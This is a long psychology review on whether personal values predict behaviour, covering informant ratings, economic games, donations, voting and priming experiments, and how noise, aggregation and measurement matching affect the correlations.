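The product matters only if the similarity between the two people and the rater's tendency to project are both sizeable. Lee, Ashton and colleagues (2009), in *Similarity and assumed similarity in personality reports of well-acquainted persons*, provide a rough figure for similarity. Among pairs of college students who knew each other well, the two students' self-reports correlated about .25 on honesty–humility and on openness to experience, two traits closely tied to values. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*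 surveyed well-acquainted pairs and found that participants projected their own level of moral character onto the other person to a moderately high degree.

If similarity is .25 and the effect of the informant's own values is .40, this adds .10 to the correlation. If the effect is .20, it adds .05. The addition could be larger for couples who have more in common than college friends. An addition of .10 is not trivial when the whole correlation may be only about .20, so Fischer has good reason to warn against accepting informant results uncritically.

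Still, projection can't explain everything informants report. Participants in the study of moral character also judged each other with reasonable accuracy, and their agreement remained moderately high after the researchers controlled for real and assumed similarity. Lee, Ashton and colleagues found self-other correlations of about .55 for all six traits they measured, including the four for which they did not report similarity between friends.

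Projection raises the correlation between Maria's values and her partner's rating, so it can't explain why informants' ratings correlate less with values than self-reports do. If Fischer is right about projection, the correlations would have been even lower with unbiased informants.

### Judging values as well as acts

Informants can also rate a person's values, and their ratings agree surprisingly well with self-ratings, given that values can't be observed directly. In *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues found a median correlation of .47 between self-ratings and others' ratings for the four broad groups of values, compared with .51 for the Big Five personality traits. *Value structure and priorities* (2018) analysed self-reports and informant reports from 422 participants. After correction for measurement bias, agreement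 ranged from .29 to .78 for the 19 narrow values and from .51 to .67 for the broad groups. Informants also ranked the values in nearly the same order of importance as the respondents had.

The extent of this agreement suggests that people are not only flattering themselves when they answer the values questionnaire, unless those who know them have been misled too.

Self-ratings and informant ratings agree about as well on values (.47) as on behaviour in the four-country study (.43), although behaviour ought to be much easier to see. The comparison is loose, because broad scores usually agree better than narrow ones and the samples differ. But informants may know a person's general outlook and infer many of the specific acts from it. If so, part of the correlation between self-rated values and informant-rated behaviour reflects agreement about values.

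A researcher can check whether informants are reporting a person's reputation instead of observed behaviour by choosing countable acts and asking informants whether they have seen each one, heard about it or are guessing. If the guesses correlate with values as strongly as the reports of acts they have seen, the informants are reporting the person's reputation.

### Acts that a partner misses

Fischer acknowledges that defenders of self-report answer his objection by arguing that only the respondent was present on every occasion. A partner who has missed half of the relevant acts gives a noisier rating, and noise lowers the rating's correlation with anything else, including values.

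The agreement between self-ratings and partner ratings gives an idea of how much rating errors weaken the correlation between values and behaviour. Suppose self-ratings correlate .80 with actual behaviour and the partner's errors are unrelated to the respondent's. Agreement is then the product of the two ratings' correlations with actual behaviour, so dividing it by .80 gives the partner's correlation. The last two columns show the correlations each rating would have with the value if the true correlation were .30 and nobody's ratings were biased. They don't account for errors in the value scores.

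| Self-other agreement | Accuracy of the partner's rating | Correlation with self-rating | Correlation with partner's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| .29 | .36 | .24 | .11 |
| .43 | .54 | .24 | .16 |
| .61 | .76 | .24 | .23 |

At average agreement, the self-report correlation in this example is .24 and the partner's is .16, a ratio of 1.5, even with no self-presentation or shared method. The ratio Podsakoff and colleagues found, 1.65, is not much higher, so lower correlations from partners are weak evidence that self-reports are inflated. The partner's correlation is also further from the true value of .30.

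The table is also relevant to comparisons between values. Holidays and family customs are public and have dates, so a partner should be able to rate traditional behaviour accurately. Many precautions people take for their own security are private or consist of not doing something, so a partner may not notice them. Tradition could therefore correlate more strongly with partner-rated behaviour than security does, even if both values guided behaviour equally. Anyone who ranks values by informant correlations should also report the self-other agreement for each behaviour.

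The assumption that self-ratings are .80 accurate carries much of this argument, and two raters cannot test it. Three can. If the respondent, her partner and a colleague all rate the same behaviour, and their mistakes are unrelated, the accuracy of the self-rating is

√(self–partner agreement × self–colleague agreement / partner–colleague agreement)

and the accuracy of the other two follows in the same way. With invented agreements of .45 between self and partner, .35 between self and colleague and .30 between partner and colleague, the accuracies are .72, .62 and .48. Suppose a value correlates .35 with the self-rating, .19 with the partner's rating and .14 with the colleague's. Dividing each correlation by the accuracy of its rating gives .49, .31 and .29. The two informants now agree on a true correlation of about .30, and the self-report stands well above it. With a true correlation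 of .30, an unbiased self-rating would have correlated only about .22 with the value, so roughly .13 of the .35 would be due to one person having answered both questionnaires.

For this to work, the partner and the colleague should not know each other well. If they have heard the same stories about Maria, their mistakes will be related and their ratings will agree too closely. The formula then makes her self-rating look less accurate than it is and overstates its bias. All three must also be able to see the acts, which rules out the heating at home and anything else she does only when her colleague isn't there.

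## Observing choices in experiments and everyday records

A partner's rating of a person depends on how well the partner knows them and how fond the partner is of them. Researchers can avoid relying on such opinions by observing behaviour directly or using records of it. Most of this evidence comes from economic games, in which people divide money under fixed rules.

Games also make motives easier to interpret. PsyPost's *Homo economicus vs homo sociologicus* (2014) reports why two researchers, Tao and Au, used the dictator game. Someone who helps another person may be acting on altruistic values, but may also expect a favour in return or want to avoid a penalty. In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how much of a reward to share, and the other can only accept it. The dictator earns nothing by giving, so a gift probably shows concern for the other player, or at least a wish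 to look generous to the experimenter.

### A choice that cost twenty cents

Schwartz (1996), in *Value Priorities and Behavior*, describes a game he designed with Liron Natan and Gary Bornstein. Ninety students at the Hebrew University, half of them women, rated 56 values as guiding principles in their lives. Immediately afterwards, each student learned that they had an anonymous partner from the same small group and chose one of three ways to allocate money. Students received what they took for themselves plus whatever their partner gave them.

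The table gives the payoffs in shekels, with 2.5 shekels worth about a dollar. The students did not see the labels in the first column.

| Choice | Takes for herself | Gives her partner | Her total if the partner cooperates | Her total if the partner chooses individualism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Individualism | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Competition | 2.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

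A student earns half a shekel more from individualism than from cooperation, whatever her partner does. But if both students cooperate, they earn 4.5 shekels each, and if both choose individualism, they earn only 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating but both lose if neither cooperates. Competition earns her the same as cooperation and leaves her partner with two shekels less than cooperation would, so the only reason to choose it is to try to earn more than her partner.

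Cooperating correlated .38 with valuing benevolence, slightly less with valuing universalism, and −.37 with valuing power. The correlations for self-direction, stimulation, security and tradition were near zero, as Schwartz had predicted, and the order of the ten correlations followed the circle of values. Among students who ranked benevolence high and power low, 87 per cent cooperated, compared with 35 to 43 per cent for the other three combinations. Valuing benevolence apparently made little difference among students who also valued power.

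The best weighted combination of the six values that Schwartz expected to matter had a correlation of .53 with cooperation (the multiple correlation). With only 90 people, the weights partly fit chance differences, and the standard correction for this lowers the correlation to about .48. The correlation of .38 for benevolence has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about .19 to .54.

*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 770 studies of personality traits and behaviour in six economic games. The average correlations for the 51 traits ranged from −.18 to .26. Traits are not values, but given this range, a correlation of .38 from one small sample is probably an overestimate.

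Two details of Schwartz's design may also have strengthened the link between the students' values and their choices. The students had just rated 56 values, so those who rated helpfulness as important may have wanted to act consistently with that rating. Cooperating also cost them only half a shekel, about twenty cents. A researcher could test both explanations by collecting the value ratings some weeks earlier and increasing the amount of money at stake.

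### Whether universalism is the only value that matters

In his chapter for Roccas and Sagiv, Fischer concludes that universalism has a moderately strong association with choices that benefit others in economic games, and that this is the only reliable effect across a large number of studies. Schwartz's experiment doesn't fit this conclusion well, since benevolence and power predicted cooperation at least as strongly as universalism did.

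In *To compete or to cooperate*, Sagiv, Sverdlik and Schwarz (2011) found that people contributed more in a game framed as cooperation if they valued universalism and benevolence, and less if they valued power, achievement or hedonism. Personality traits did not predict these contributions. In a second game, framed as a competition, people contributed more if they ranked benevolence above power.

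Sagiv and colleagues explain these results by proposing that values change how people see the payoffs. Schwartz's game shows how this could work. Choosing cooperation over individualism costs a student half a shekel and gives her partner one shekel more. If she values a shekel for her partner more than half a shekel for herself, cooperation is the better choice for her. A student who wants to be ahead of her partner chooses competition instead. On this account, neither student is acting against her interests, because they care about different outcomes.

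The best evidence for Fischer's conclusion comes from Lönnqvist, Wichardt and colleagues (2013), in *Personal Values and Pro-Social Behaviour in Strategic Interactions*. They analysed all 41 samples in which they had measured values and behaviour in games for money, covering 1,289 people in China, Finland, Germany, Israel and the West Bank. They had not previously published 39 of these samples, which makes the result more trustworthy than a literature review, because journals tend to publish studies that find a relation.

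Values, and universalism in particular, predicted some decisions in the games but not others. In a trust game, one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to return. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing.

| Decision | Why a purely selfish player might also do it | Did values predict it? |
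|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | No reason, if the two play only once | Yes |
| Returning money in a trust game | No reason, once the money has arrived | Yes |
| Sending money in a trust game | The other player may return more than she sent | No |
| Offering a good share in an ultimatum game | The other player may reject a mean offer | No |
| Accepting an offer in an ultimatum game | Any offer is better than nothing | No |

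Lönnqvist and colleagues call the first two decisions value-expressive, because they fit one value or several compatible ones. The other three are value-ambivalent, as working was for the app users in the study by Skimina and colleagues. Lönnqvist and colleagues also expected choices in the dictator game to express values strongly, and found this in a further study of 56 people. The distinction matters when choosing an outcome measure. An offer in an ultimatum game, for example, is a poor test of whether kind people act kindly, even though a generous offer looks kind to an observer.

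*Do Human Values Explain Economic Behavior*, an experimental study with a wider range of tasks, supports part of this account. Values helped explain behaviour in games with other players, but not choices between lotteries or between earlier and later payments. Values therefore seem to matter more when a choice affects someone else.

Differences in who receives the money could help reconcile Fischer's conclusion with the stronger results for benevolence. Universalism should matter more than benevolence when the other player is a stranger. Schwartz instead paired students with somebody from their own small group, and he predicted that benevolence would matter most because cooperating there was more a matter of ordinary decency than of social justice.

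Schwartz's survey also used scales of different lengths, with eight items for universalism, five for benevolence and three for power. Longer scales are usually more reliable, so an effect of universalism could appear more consistently across studies even if benevolence and power influenced behaviour just as much. Fischer's reading reasonably describes which result recurs most often, but it doesn't establish that universalism is the only value that affects how people share money.

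Even universalism does not predict cooperation in everyone. An earlier paper by Lönnqvist and colleagues, *The Moderating Effect of Conformism Values* (2009), reports two studies in which 42 and 734 participants played prisoner's dilemmas for money. People who valued universalism made more altruistic choices only if they considered conformity relatively unimportant. In the larger study, a sense of moral obligation accounted for this difference. Conformists may instead do what they think others expect, which fits Bardi and Schwartz's argument about norms. If universalism correlated .30 with cooperation in one half of a sample and zero in the other, the correlation across the whole sample would be only about .15.

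### From a game to everyday conduct

Games are of interest mainly as measures of how people behave outside the laboratory, and Thielmann and colleagues match each game with everyday situations. The dictator game resembles giving to charity, and the prisoner's dilemma resembles two colleagues working on a joint task. In a public goods game, players pay into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them, much as flatmates all benefit from the housework any of them does.

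Even where the rules of the two settings are similar, people may behave differently in them. The consistency of people's choices across games gives some indication of how far those choices generalise. Thielmann and colleagues report that behaviour in the same game correlates about .70 to .80 from one occasion to the next, while behaviour in different games correlates only about .40. If each game has a reliability of .75, correcting for measurement error would raise the .40 to about .53. People are therefore much less consistent between games than within one, even though all the games involve strangers and small sums of money. A researcher should not expect choices in a game to predict how somebody treats a sick neighbour any better than they predict choices in another game.

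Beliefs about the other player also affect the result. In an experiment in *The added value of perceived values*, participants in a prisoner's dilemma tended to cooperate more when they learned that their partner cared about other people's welfare. A low rate of cooperation may therefore come from distrust. Distrust matters less among friends and colleagues, whose habits people already know, so games with strangers may understate how much values guide behaviour in close relationships.

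Fischer gives a reason to expect the opposite, that correlations from games are too high as estimates for daily life. He draws on construal level theory, which holds that people judge distant events by how desirable they are and near ones by how practical they are. Values are abstract, and so are decisions in a game. Helping a neighbour move house takes time and physical effort, and such practicalities may leave less room for values to influence the decision. Studies of games alone cannot determine which of these two effects is larger, because that requires a record of what the same players do outside the laboratory.

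### Donations, requests and temptations

Real donations are closer to ordinary life. In *Subliminal Influence on Generosity*, Andersson, Miettinen and colleagues (2016) invited members of a Finnish university's subject pool, most of them students, to divide 20 euros between themselves and a charity. Participants made this decision for each of ten well-known charities, and the experimenters carried out one of the ten decisions, chosen at random. Participants had filled in a values questionnaire at home a week earlier.

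The researchers were mainly interested in priming, so half of the 307 participants saw words related to universalism flash on the screen before each decision. The other half saw neutral words, so the universalism primes could not have influenced their donations. In this neutral group, people who scored above the median on universalism gave an average of 10.75 euros, and those who scored below it gave 9.10 euros.

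The paper doesn't convert this difference into a correlation, but it can be estimated roughly. Judging by the standard errors, donations had a standard deviation of about 4.4 euros, so the two averages were 0.38 standard deviations apart. The averages of the two halves of a bell curve are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, which gives a correlation of .38 / 1.6, or about .23. With only about 140 people in the comparison, the true correlation could be anywhere from close to zero to above .40.

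The difference varied a good deal between charities. The table shows average donations in euros among people who saw neutral words.

| Charity | Low universalism | High universalism | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNHCR and Finnish Refugee Help | 8.59 | 11.13 | 2.54 |
| WWF | 8.92 | 11.18 | 2.26 |
| Red Cross Catastrophe Fund | 11.11 | 12.49 | 1.38 |
| Mannerheim League for Child Welfare | 9.66 | 10.49 | 0.83 |
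| Friends of the University Hospital for Children | 10.63 | 10.05 | −0.58 |

The averages for high universalism appear to include some people without a usable questionnaire, which probably makes the differences slightly too small. The pattern fits the theory, since universalism includes concern for refugees and wildlife, while people with little concern for distant strangers may still care about a local children's hospital. A researcher who had recorded only the hospital donations would have concluded that universalism is unrelated to giving.

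Participants in a laboratory know that researchers are studying them, and the money they give away is money they have just received. Daniel and colleagues avoided both problems in a study that Sanderson and McQuilkin describe in their chapter for Roccas and Sagiv. To see who would help, Daniel's team wrote to 722 people in Germany, Scotland, Israel and Turkey who had already completed a values survey, falsely told them that some of the data had gone missing, and asked them to fill in part of the survey again.

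People who valued self-transcendence helped more, and people who valued self-enhancement or openness to change helped less. When each country was analysed separately, the balance between self-transcendence and self-enhancement predicted helping significantly only in Turkey. The correlations did not differ significantly between countries, however, so this isn't good evidence of a cultural difference. With about 180 people per country on average, a correlation has to reach about .15 to be significant, so a weak relation would often not be significant.

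Although nobody knew that the request was a test, the outcome is ambiguous. An email that went to a spam folder counts as a refusal, and people who fill in a form a second time may be obeying the researcher more than being kind.

There is less evidence on misconduct. The same chapter reports that Feldman and colleagues found self-enhancement values correlated .20 with cheating to win money and .10 with lying. They regard their measures as crude, especially the one for lying, and the correlations as probably too low. Sanderson and McQuilkin add that values are much more strongly associated with attitudes towards unethical behaviour than with the behaviour itself. Shared method variance could explain this difference, since values and attitudes are both measured by questionnaire, but so could a crude test of lying.

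### Votes, occupations and digital records

Researchers often cite voting as an example of values influencing behaviour in real life. Values should mainly predict which party a person chooses, but electoral registers show only whether that person voted.

The largest recent study of party choice therefore relies on self-reports. *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* (Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, 2024) analysed answers from 20,464 people who had named the party they voted for in the last national election. Experts had rated each party's position. Values shared 8 per cent of their variance (a correlation of about .28) with the party's position on cultural issues, such as civil liberties and national tradition, 4 per cent (about .20) with its position on economic issues, and 1 per cent with populist voting.

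Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen argue that political attitudes can't stand in for actual voting behaviour. The two do differ, but a remembered vote is also a stand-in for the actual one. Respondents only name a party and the experts supply the score, so a habit of ticking high numbers can't raise the correlation, as it can with most self-reports. Misremembering could still raise it if people whose outlook has changed since the election name the party that now suits them.

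Schwartz's 1996 paper includes a similar study from Israel, which he did with Marina Barnea. In 1990, a representative sample of Jewish adults rated their values and named the party they had supported in 1988. Predictions based on values alone placed 51 per cent of the 769 voters in the correct one of eight party groups. That is a modest improvement on guessing Likud every time, which would have been right for 40 per cent, because 310 of them had voted for Likud. The clearest difference was between supporters of the religious parties, who rated tradition 5.49 on average, and those of the most liberal group, who rated it 2.45.

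Occupation is easier to check than a vote, because researchers can recruit people through their workplace or degree course. In another chapter for Roccas and Sagiv, Arieli and Tenne-Gazit review studies in which managers, accountants and business students valued self-enhancement more, and self-transcendence less, than teachers, social work students and employees of an environmental organisation. These choices have consequences for decades, unlike a twenty-cent decision. But years of work may have shaped people's values, which seem able to change even within days. Fischer describes a religious festival with chanting and prayer, where he and Roepstorff questioned 137 participants, sampled at random over eleven days, and found that values became less self-centred and more concerned with others as the festival went on.

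Some records describe whole societies. Bardi and colleagues counted value-related words in American newspapers over about a hundred years and compared the counts with official statistics. In years when newspapers used words such as "freedom" and "independence" more often, voter turnout tended to be higher. When they used words for power more often, a larger share of the population tended to be in the army. Neither measure relies on self-report. However, the study compares years instead of people, and a war can increase both the use of power words and the share of people in the army, whatever individual soldiers value.

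Digital records capture many more acts per person. In *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, Kalimeri and colleagues (2019) combined questionnaires on values with web browsing and smartphone records from 7,633 Americans. Statistical models trained to infer each person's characteristics from the records predicted demographics well but were less successful with values. Such records show which sites and apps people opened, and much of that behaviour has no clear connection to any one value. For example, people may read the same article on climate change whether they agree with it or find it ridiculous.

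Purchase records and electricity meters capture acts more closely linked to a value, such as buying organic food or saving power, but they also capture much that is unrelated to it. If a supermarket has no record of Maria buying organic milk, she may dislike the price or buy it at the market instead. Researchers who use such data should therefore choose the relevant acts before looking at the correlations.

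A study would be most informative if it compared a value's correlation with people's reports of an act and its correlation with a record of the same act. This section contains no such pair of correlations. The nearest example is the comparison of reported and recorded turnout in the United States, but it concerns education instead of values. Comparing a correlation from Schwartz's game with one from another researcher's questionnaire is no substitute, because the people, acts and scales all differ.

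### Evidence from moral identity

Research on moral identity, a neighbouring field, has enough studies for a rough comparison between types of outcome. Moral identity is how central being moral is to a person's sense of who they are. It overlaps with benevolence, but people don't rank it against competing goals such as success or pleasure, and few would admit to caring little about being moral.

Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?*, pooled 111 studies and found an average correlation of .22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. The correlation did not differ significantly between helping others, acting ethically and refraining from antisocial acts. It was larger in studies that relied entirely on self-reports, and smallest in studies that measured moral identity indirectly or tried to activate it by priming.

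Researchers suspect a difference in the same direction for values, but it may not be the same size, because self-presentation probably affects answers about being a good person more than answers about the relative importance of tradition and excitement. The studies that used self-reports also differed from those that observed behaviour in other ways, including which acts they covered and how many.

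### Experiments that change or activate values

Some of the best-known evidence that values affect behaviour comes from experiments in which researchers tried to change people's values. Milton Rokeach developed a method he called self-confrontation, in which students ranked their values and then learned that supporters of civil rights ranked freedom and equality close together, while opponents cared a great deal about their own freedom and little about other people's. In his earlier experiments, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People wrote to the students some months later and invited them to join. More of the students who had gone through the procedure joined than of those who had not.

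Sanderson and McQuilkin describe a 1970 follow-up by Rokeach and McLellan. Four months after the session, McLellan wrote to all participants about a new Committee to End Racism. They could give money to a legal defence fund, express support, join, or volunteer for the autumn elections. Few people replied, but commitment was stronger in both groups that had received the information about civil rights supporters than in the control group. Because the request came by letter and after a delay, the students were probably not simply trying to please the experimenter. However, the difference came from a small number of people.

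Arieli and colleagues had Israeli business students spend half an hour reading about the merits of benevolence, reflecting on what it meant to them and writing to persuade others of its importance. Afterwards, 45 per cent signed up to volunteer in the community, compared with 19 per cent of a control group. Signing up is observed behaviour, but it is still a promise to volunteer later.

Priming is a lighter intervention that aims to bring a value to mind without changing how much people care about it. Maio and colleagues had psychology students in Cardiff sort lists of words, then asked them to come back another time and help without pay. Students whose lists included words such as "forgiving" and "helpful" offered more often than a control group, and those who had sorted words about success offered less often. In a British study by Evans and colleagues, people read about a car-sharing scheme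 and then had a chance to recycle paper. The paper was recycled by 83 per cent of those who had read about environmental benefits, 39 per cent of a control group and 15 per cent of those who had read only about saving money.

Such large effects call for caution, because other laboratories have failed to reproduce some of the most famous results in priming research, including the finding that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Andersson and colleagues note that earlier studies of subtle cues and generosity had conflicting results. In their own study, the universalism words had no significant effect on donations overall. The words raised donations by 12 to 17 per cent among people who already valued universalism, but this result did not hold consistently once the researchers excluded participants who could read any of the words, which flashed up for 17 milliseconds.

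Priming experiments measure how behaviour changes when a value comes to mind. The experimenter assigns the words at random, so the people who see them have, on average, the same values as those who don't. Even a priming effect that replicated every time would therefore not show how well values predict behaviour, which requires comparing people whose values differ. Andersson and colleagues' data allow both comparisons. People who saw universalism words donated 0.44 euros more on average than those who saw neutral words, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who saw only neutral words, donations differed by 1.65 euros between those with high and low universalism scores.

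## Comparing self-reported and observed outcomes fairly

Suppose valuing universalism correlates .27 with a questionnaire about helping others, but only .17 with whether the same people gave money when a charity asked them once. This gap could appear even if everybody answered honestly, because a single donation is a noisy measure of how helpful somebody is, or because the questionnaire covers helping in general and the donation is one narrow form of it. Before concluding that self-presentation inflated the first correlation, a researcher has to work out how large a gap to expect without it.

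### How noise lowers a correlation

Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them, which psychologists call attenuation. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to what the researcher wants to measure,

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the value score × reliability of the behaviour score)

If the true correlation is .35 and the value score has a reliability of .75, the expected correlation with a behaviour questionnaire of reliability .80 is .35 × √(.75 × .80), or .27. With a single observed act of reliability .30, it is .35 × √(.75 × .30), or .17. The difference in reliability is therefore enough to produce the two figures in the opening example, even if nobody exaggerates their behaviour.

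When both correlations use the same value score, its reliability cancels out, and their ratio depends only on the reliabilities of the behaviour measures. Here the ratio is √(.30 / .80), or .61, so the single act should produce a correlation about 39 per cent lower than the questionnaire. The value score's reliability matters when comparing studies that use different value measures. By Schwartz's average reliabilities, a study using the 21-item form (.57) would find correlations 14 per cent lower than one using the 57-item form (.77), whatever the outcome measure.

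A researcher can also reverse the formula by dividing the observed correlation by the square root, which turns the .17 back into .35. This correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval around .17 runs from about −.03 to .35. After correction it runs from −.06 to .75, which is too wide to be of much use.

The correction also depends on using the right kind of reliability. In a tutorial on reliability, Revelle and Condon distinguish immediate from delayed retests, because comparing the two helps to separate lasting differences between people from passing ones. Two readings of Maria's meter in one afternoon would agree almost perfectly, but they would not show whether her use in March resembles her use in November. Values are supposed to last, so researchers should measure the behaviour again weeks later.

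Correcting for unreliability also does not remove bias. Someone who exaggerates by the same amount every time gives repeatable answers. If that exaggeration has inflated a correlation, dividing by the square root of the reliability makes it larger still.

### Averaging over many acts

Collecting more acts is safer than correcting for having collected too few. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k equally good acts:

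reliability of the average = k × reliability of one act / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability of one act)

If a single act has a reliability of .30, 30 per cent of its variance is stable and 70 per cent is noise. Averaging ten such acts leaves the stable part at 30 but cuts the noise to a tenth, or 7, which raises the reliability to 30/37, or .81. The table shows the resulting correlation with the value, holding the true correlation at .35 and the reliability of the value score at .75.

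| Acts averaged | Reliability of the behaviour score | Observed r with the value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .17 |
| 2 | .46 | .21 |
| 5 | .68 | .25 |
| 10 | .81 | .27 |
| 20 | .90 | .29 |
| 50 | .96 | .30 |

With 10 observed acts, the correlation returns to .27, the same as with the questionnaire. Increasing the number of acts to 50 raises it by only .03, and adding more cannot raise it above .30 because the value score still contains errors.

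The personality psychologist Seymour Epstein made the best-known case for averaging in four studies he published in 1979. Self-ratings, ratings by other people and objective behaviour all became much more stable as he averaged over more occasions. Once averaged, objective behaviour also correlated dependably with personality questionnaires. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how large the change can be. If behaviour on one day correlates .30 with behaviour on another, two averages of 14 days each should correlate .86.

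In *Aggregation and Beyond*, Epstein (1983) concluded that single acts tend to be too unreliable and too narrow to measure broad dispositions. As an alternative, he suggested studying events that matter so much to people that incidental influences have little effect. *Lo que he aprendido tras 40 años de investigación en personalidad* (Epstein, 2002), the Spanish version of a 1997 memoir, describes how he arrived at this view. He had studied fear in novice parachutists, whose reactions were often so consistent that statistics seemed unnecessary. When he replaced the jump with the threat of an electric shock in a laboratory, he could not reproduce the pattern, and the results were less reliable.

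For research on values, this suggests that one major decision, such as the choice of a career, may be a better outcome measure than one small donation. But few decisions are that important, and researchers can't ask people to make them again. For most behaviour, averaging is the only practical option.

### Matching the breadth of the value and the behaviour

The averaging formula treats acts as interchangeable, but they rarely are. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, cite Walter Mischel's view that people behave quite consistently over time but not very consistently across situations. Watching someone in the same situation ten times may therefore give a very reliable score for something much narrower than a value.

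Attitude researchers faced this problem decades ago. In 1934, Richard LaPiere reported that a young Chinese couple travelling with him across the United States had received courteous service almost everywhere. When he later wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, nearly all the replies were negative. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, recount how such findings accumulated until Wicker concluded in 1969 that correlations between attitudes and behaviour are "rarely above .30". They also cite the objection that whoever answered LaPiere's letter may not have been the person who had served the couple.

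Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, proposed that the two measures have to correspond. They described any behaviour by its action, target, context and time. Enrolling (action) in an evening course (target) at the local college (context) next term (time) specifies all four, while a question about education in general specifies only a target. In the studies they reviewed, attitudes predicted behaviour strongly only when at least the action and the target matched.

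A value by definition holds across situations, so it isn't tied to a particular action, context or time. Valuing nature should therefore predict a broad set of green acts over a year better than it predicts whether someone picks up one bottle in a park.

Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, tested this with attitudes and observed behaviour. They measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a medium-sized town and, over the next eight months, gave each of them opportunities to perform various environmental acts. Attitudes correlated .29 on average with the single acts and .62 with an index that combined them. The sample is small, so the confidence interval around .62 is wide, from about .40 to .77. Exaggerated self-reports of behaviour can't explain the rise, because the researchers observed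 the behaviour themselves.

In an earlier study by Fishbein and Ajzen, attitudes to religion generally predicted single religious acts poorly but correlated between .61 and .71 with a total over 100 acts. Participants reported both their attitudes and their acts, which may have raised these correlations. Sivacek and Crano, whose study Ajzen and colleagues also describe, asked students their attitudes to a proposed compulsory exam, then recorded whether they signed a petition against it, whether they volunteered to help the campaign, and how many hours they pledged. Attitudes correlated between .34 and .43 with each measure and .60 with a scale combining all three.

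Averaging could have produced all these increases by removing noise alone. Ajzen and colleagues argue that it also makes the measure more valid, because no single act captures the whole meaning of a concept like discrimination, however reliably a researcher records that act. An invented example separates the two effects. Suppose a general tendency to act green accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in any one green act. Another 40 per cent comes from lasting influences on that act alone, such as how far somebody lives from the recycling bins, and 50 per cent is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Assume also that the value correlates .50 with the general tendency and that the value score has no error.

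| What the researcher records | Correlation with the value |
|---|---|
| One act, once | .16 |
| The same act, ten times | .21 |
| Ten different acts, once each | .36 |

The average of ten recycling trips would have a retest reliability of .91, and correcting for the remaining noise would raise its correlation with the value only from .21 to .22. Recording ten different acts takes no more observations and shows that the value has more to do with behaviour than a researcher who looked only at reliability would conclude.

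Adding more acts does not always help, however, and Epstein warned that inappropriate aggregation can reduce both reliability and validity. Suppose a researcher added ten acts to the ten in the earlier example. If the new acts were unrelated to the value but correlated with each other as strongly as the old ones do, the total's correlation with the value would fall from .27 to .19. Acts that some people perform out of thrift and others out of concern for nature carry this risk.

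### Does matching matter more than who reports the behaviour?

Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, pooled 88 studies in which attitudes predicted later behaviour and found an average correlation of .38. He compared groups of studies using q, the difference between two correlations after a transformation that stretches the scale towards its ends. Correlations were higher in studies with self-reported behaviour (q = .22, about the difference between .28 and .47). They were also higher when attitudes and behaviour were measured at the same level of specificity (q = .47, the difference between .54 and .13). Ajzen and colleagues quote .54 and .13 as the average correlations with and without this match in eight of the studies, which varied only the match.

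So matching made more difference than the source of the report, and the evidence on matching is better controlled. Still, .22 is a sizeable difference, which may come partly from noise in the observed acts and partly from bias.

Matching can also introduce bias when both measures are questionnaires. In one study that Ajzen and colleagues cite, people gave their attitude to "exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week for the next fortnight". Two weeks later they said whether they had exercised for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, in the past fortnight, and the correlation was .53. The two questions match on every element, but they also share most of their words, which makes it easy to give consistent answers. Only matching the attitude question to a record or observation of the behaviour avoids this.

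### Tasks on which people barely differ

Laboratory tasks can be noisy for a reason that has little to do with carelessness. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, note that questionnaires and tasks meant to measure the same thing usually correlate between 0 and .20 on average. They found this for self-control, empathy, emotional intelligence, risk preference and creativity. One reason they give follows from the definition of reliability:

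reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

A task can be unreliable because its errors are large or because people hardly differ on it. Experimenters usually want people not to differ. In the Stroop task, participants name the colour in which a word is printed, and nearly everybody is slower when the word "green" appears in red. The effect is therefore easy to demonstrate but poor at telling people apart. If the error variance is 4 and the variance between people is 6, the reliability is .60. If an experimenter refines the task until the variance between people falls to 1, the reliability drops to .20, although the average effect is now easier to detect.

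In *The Reliability Paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) measured the reliability of several such tasks and found many well below the usual standards. They stress that the tasks can still be valid and robust for comparing conditions. Acts borrowed from priming experiments may also be unreliable for comparing individuals, if nearly everybody who reads the priming words performs them.

For yes-or-no acts, the share of people who perform the act limits how strongly it can correlate with a value score. If 95 per cent of people help, and the 5 per cent who refuse are exactly those who care least, the correlation with a normally distributed score is still only .47. With an equally perfect split at 50 per cent, it is .80. Researchers should therefore look for acts that come closer to an even split, and a pilot study can show how many people perform each act.

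Dang and colleagues also point to differences that averaging cannot remove. Questionnaires ask how people usually behave in ordinary life, while tasks often present unusual material and ask people to do their best. In one study they cite, people with manipulative, callous or narcissistic traits did as well as others on a reliable test of empathy but rated themselves much lower on an empathy questionnaire. They may be able to empathise without being inclined to. Values research usually aims to measure inclination, so a task that measures skill is the wrong outcome measure even when it is highly reliable.

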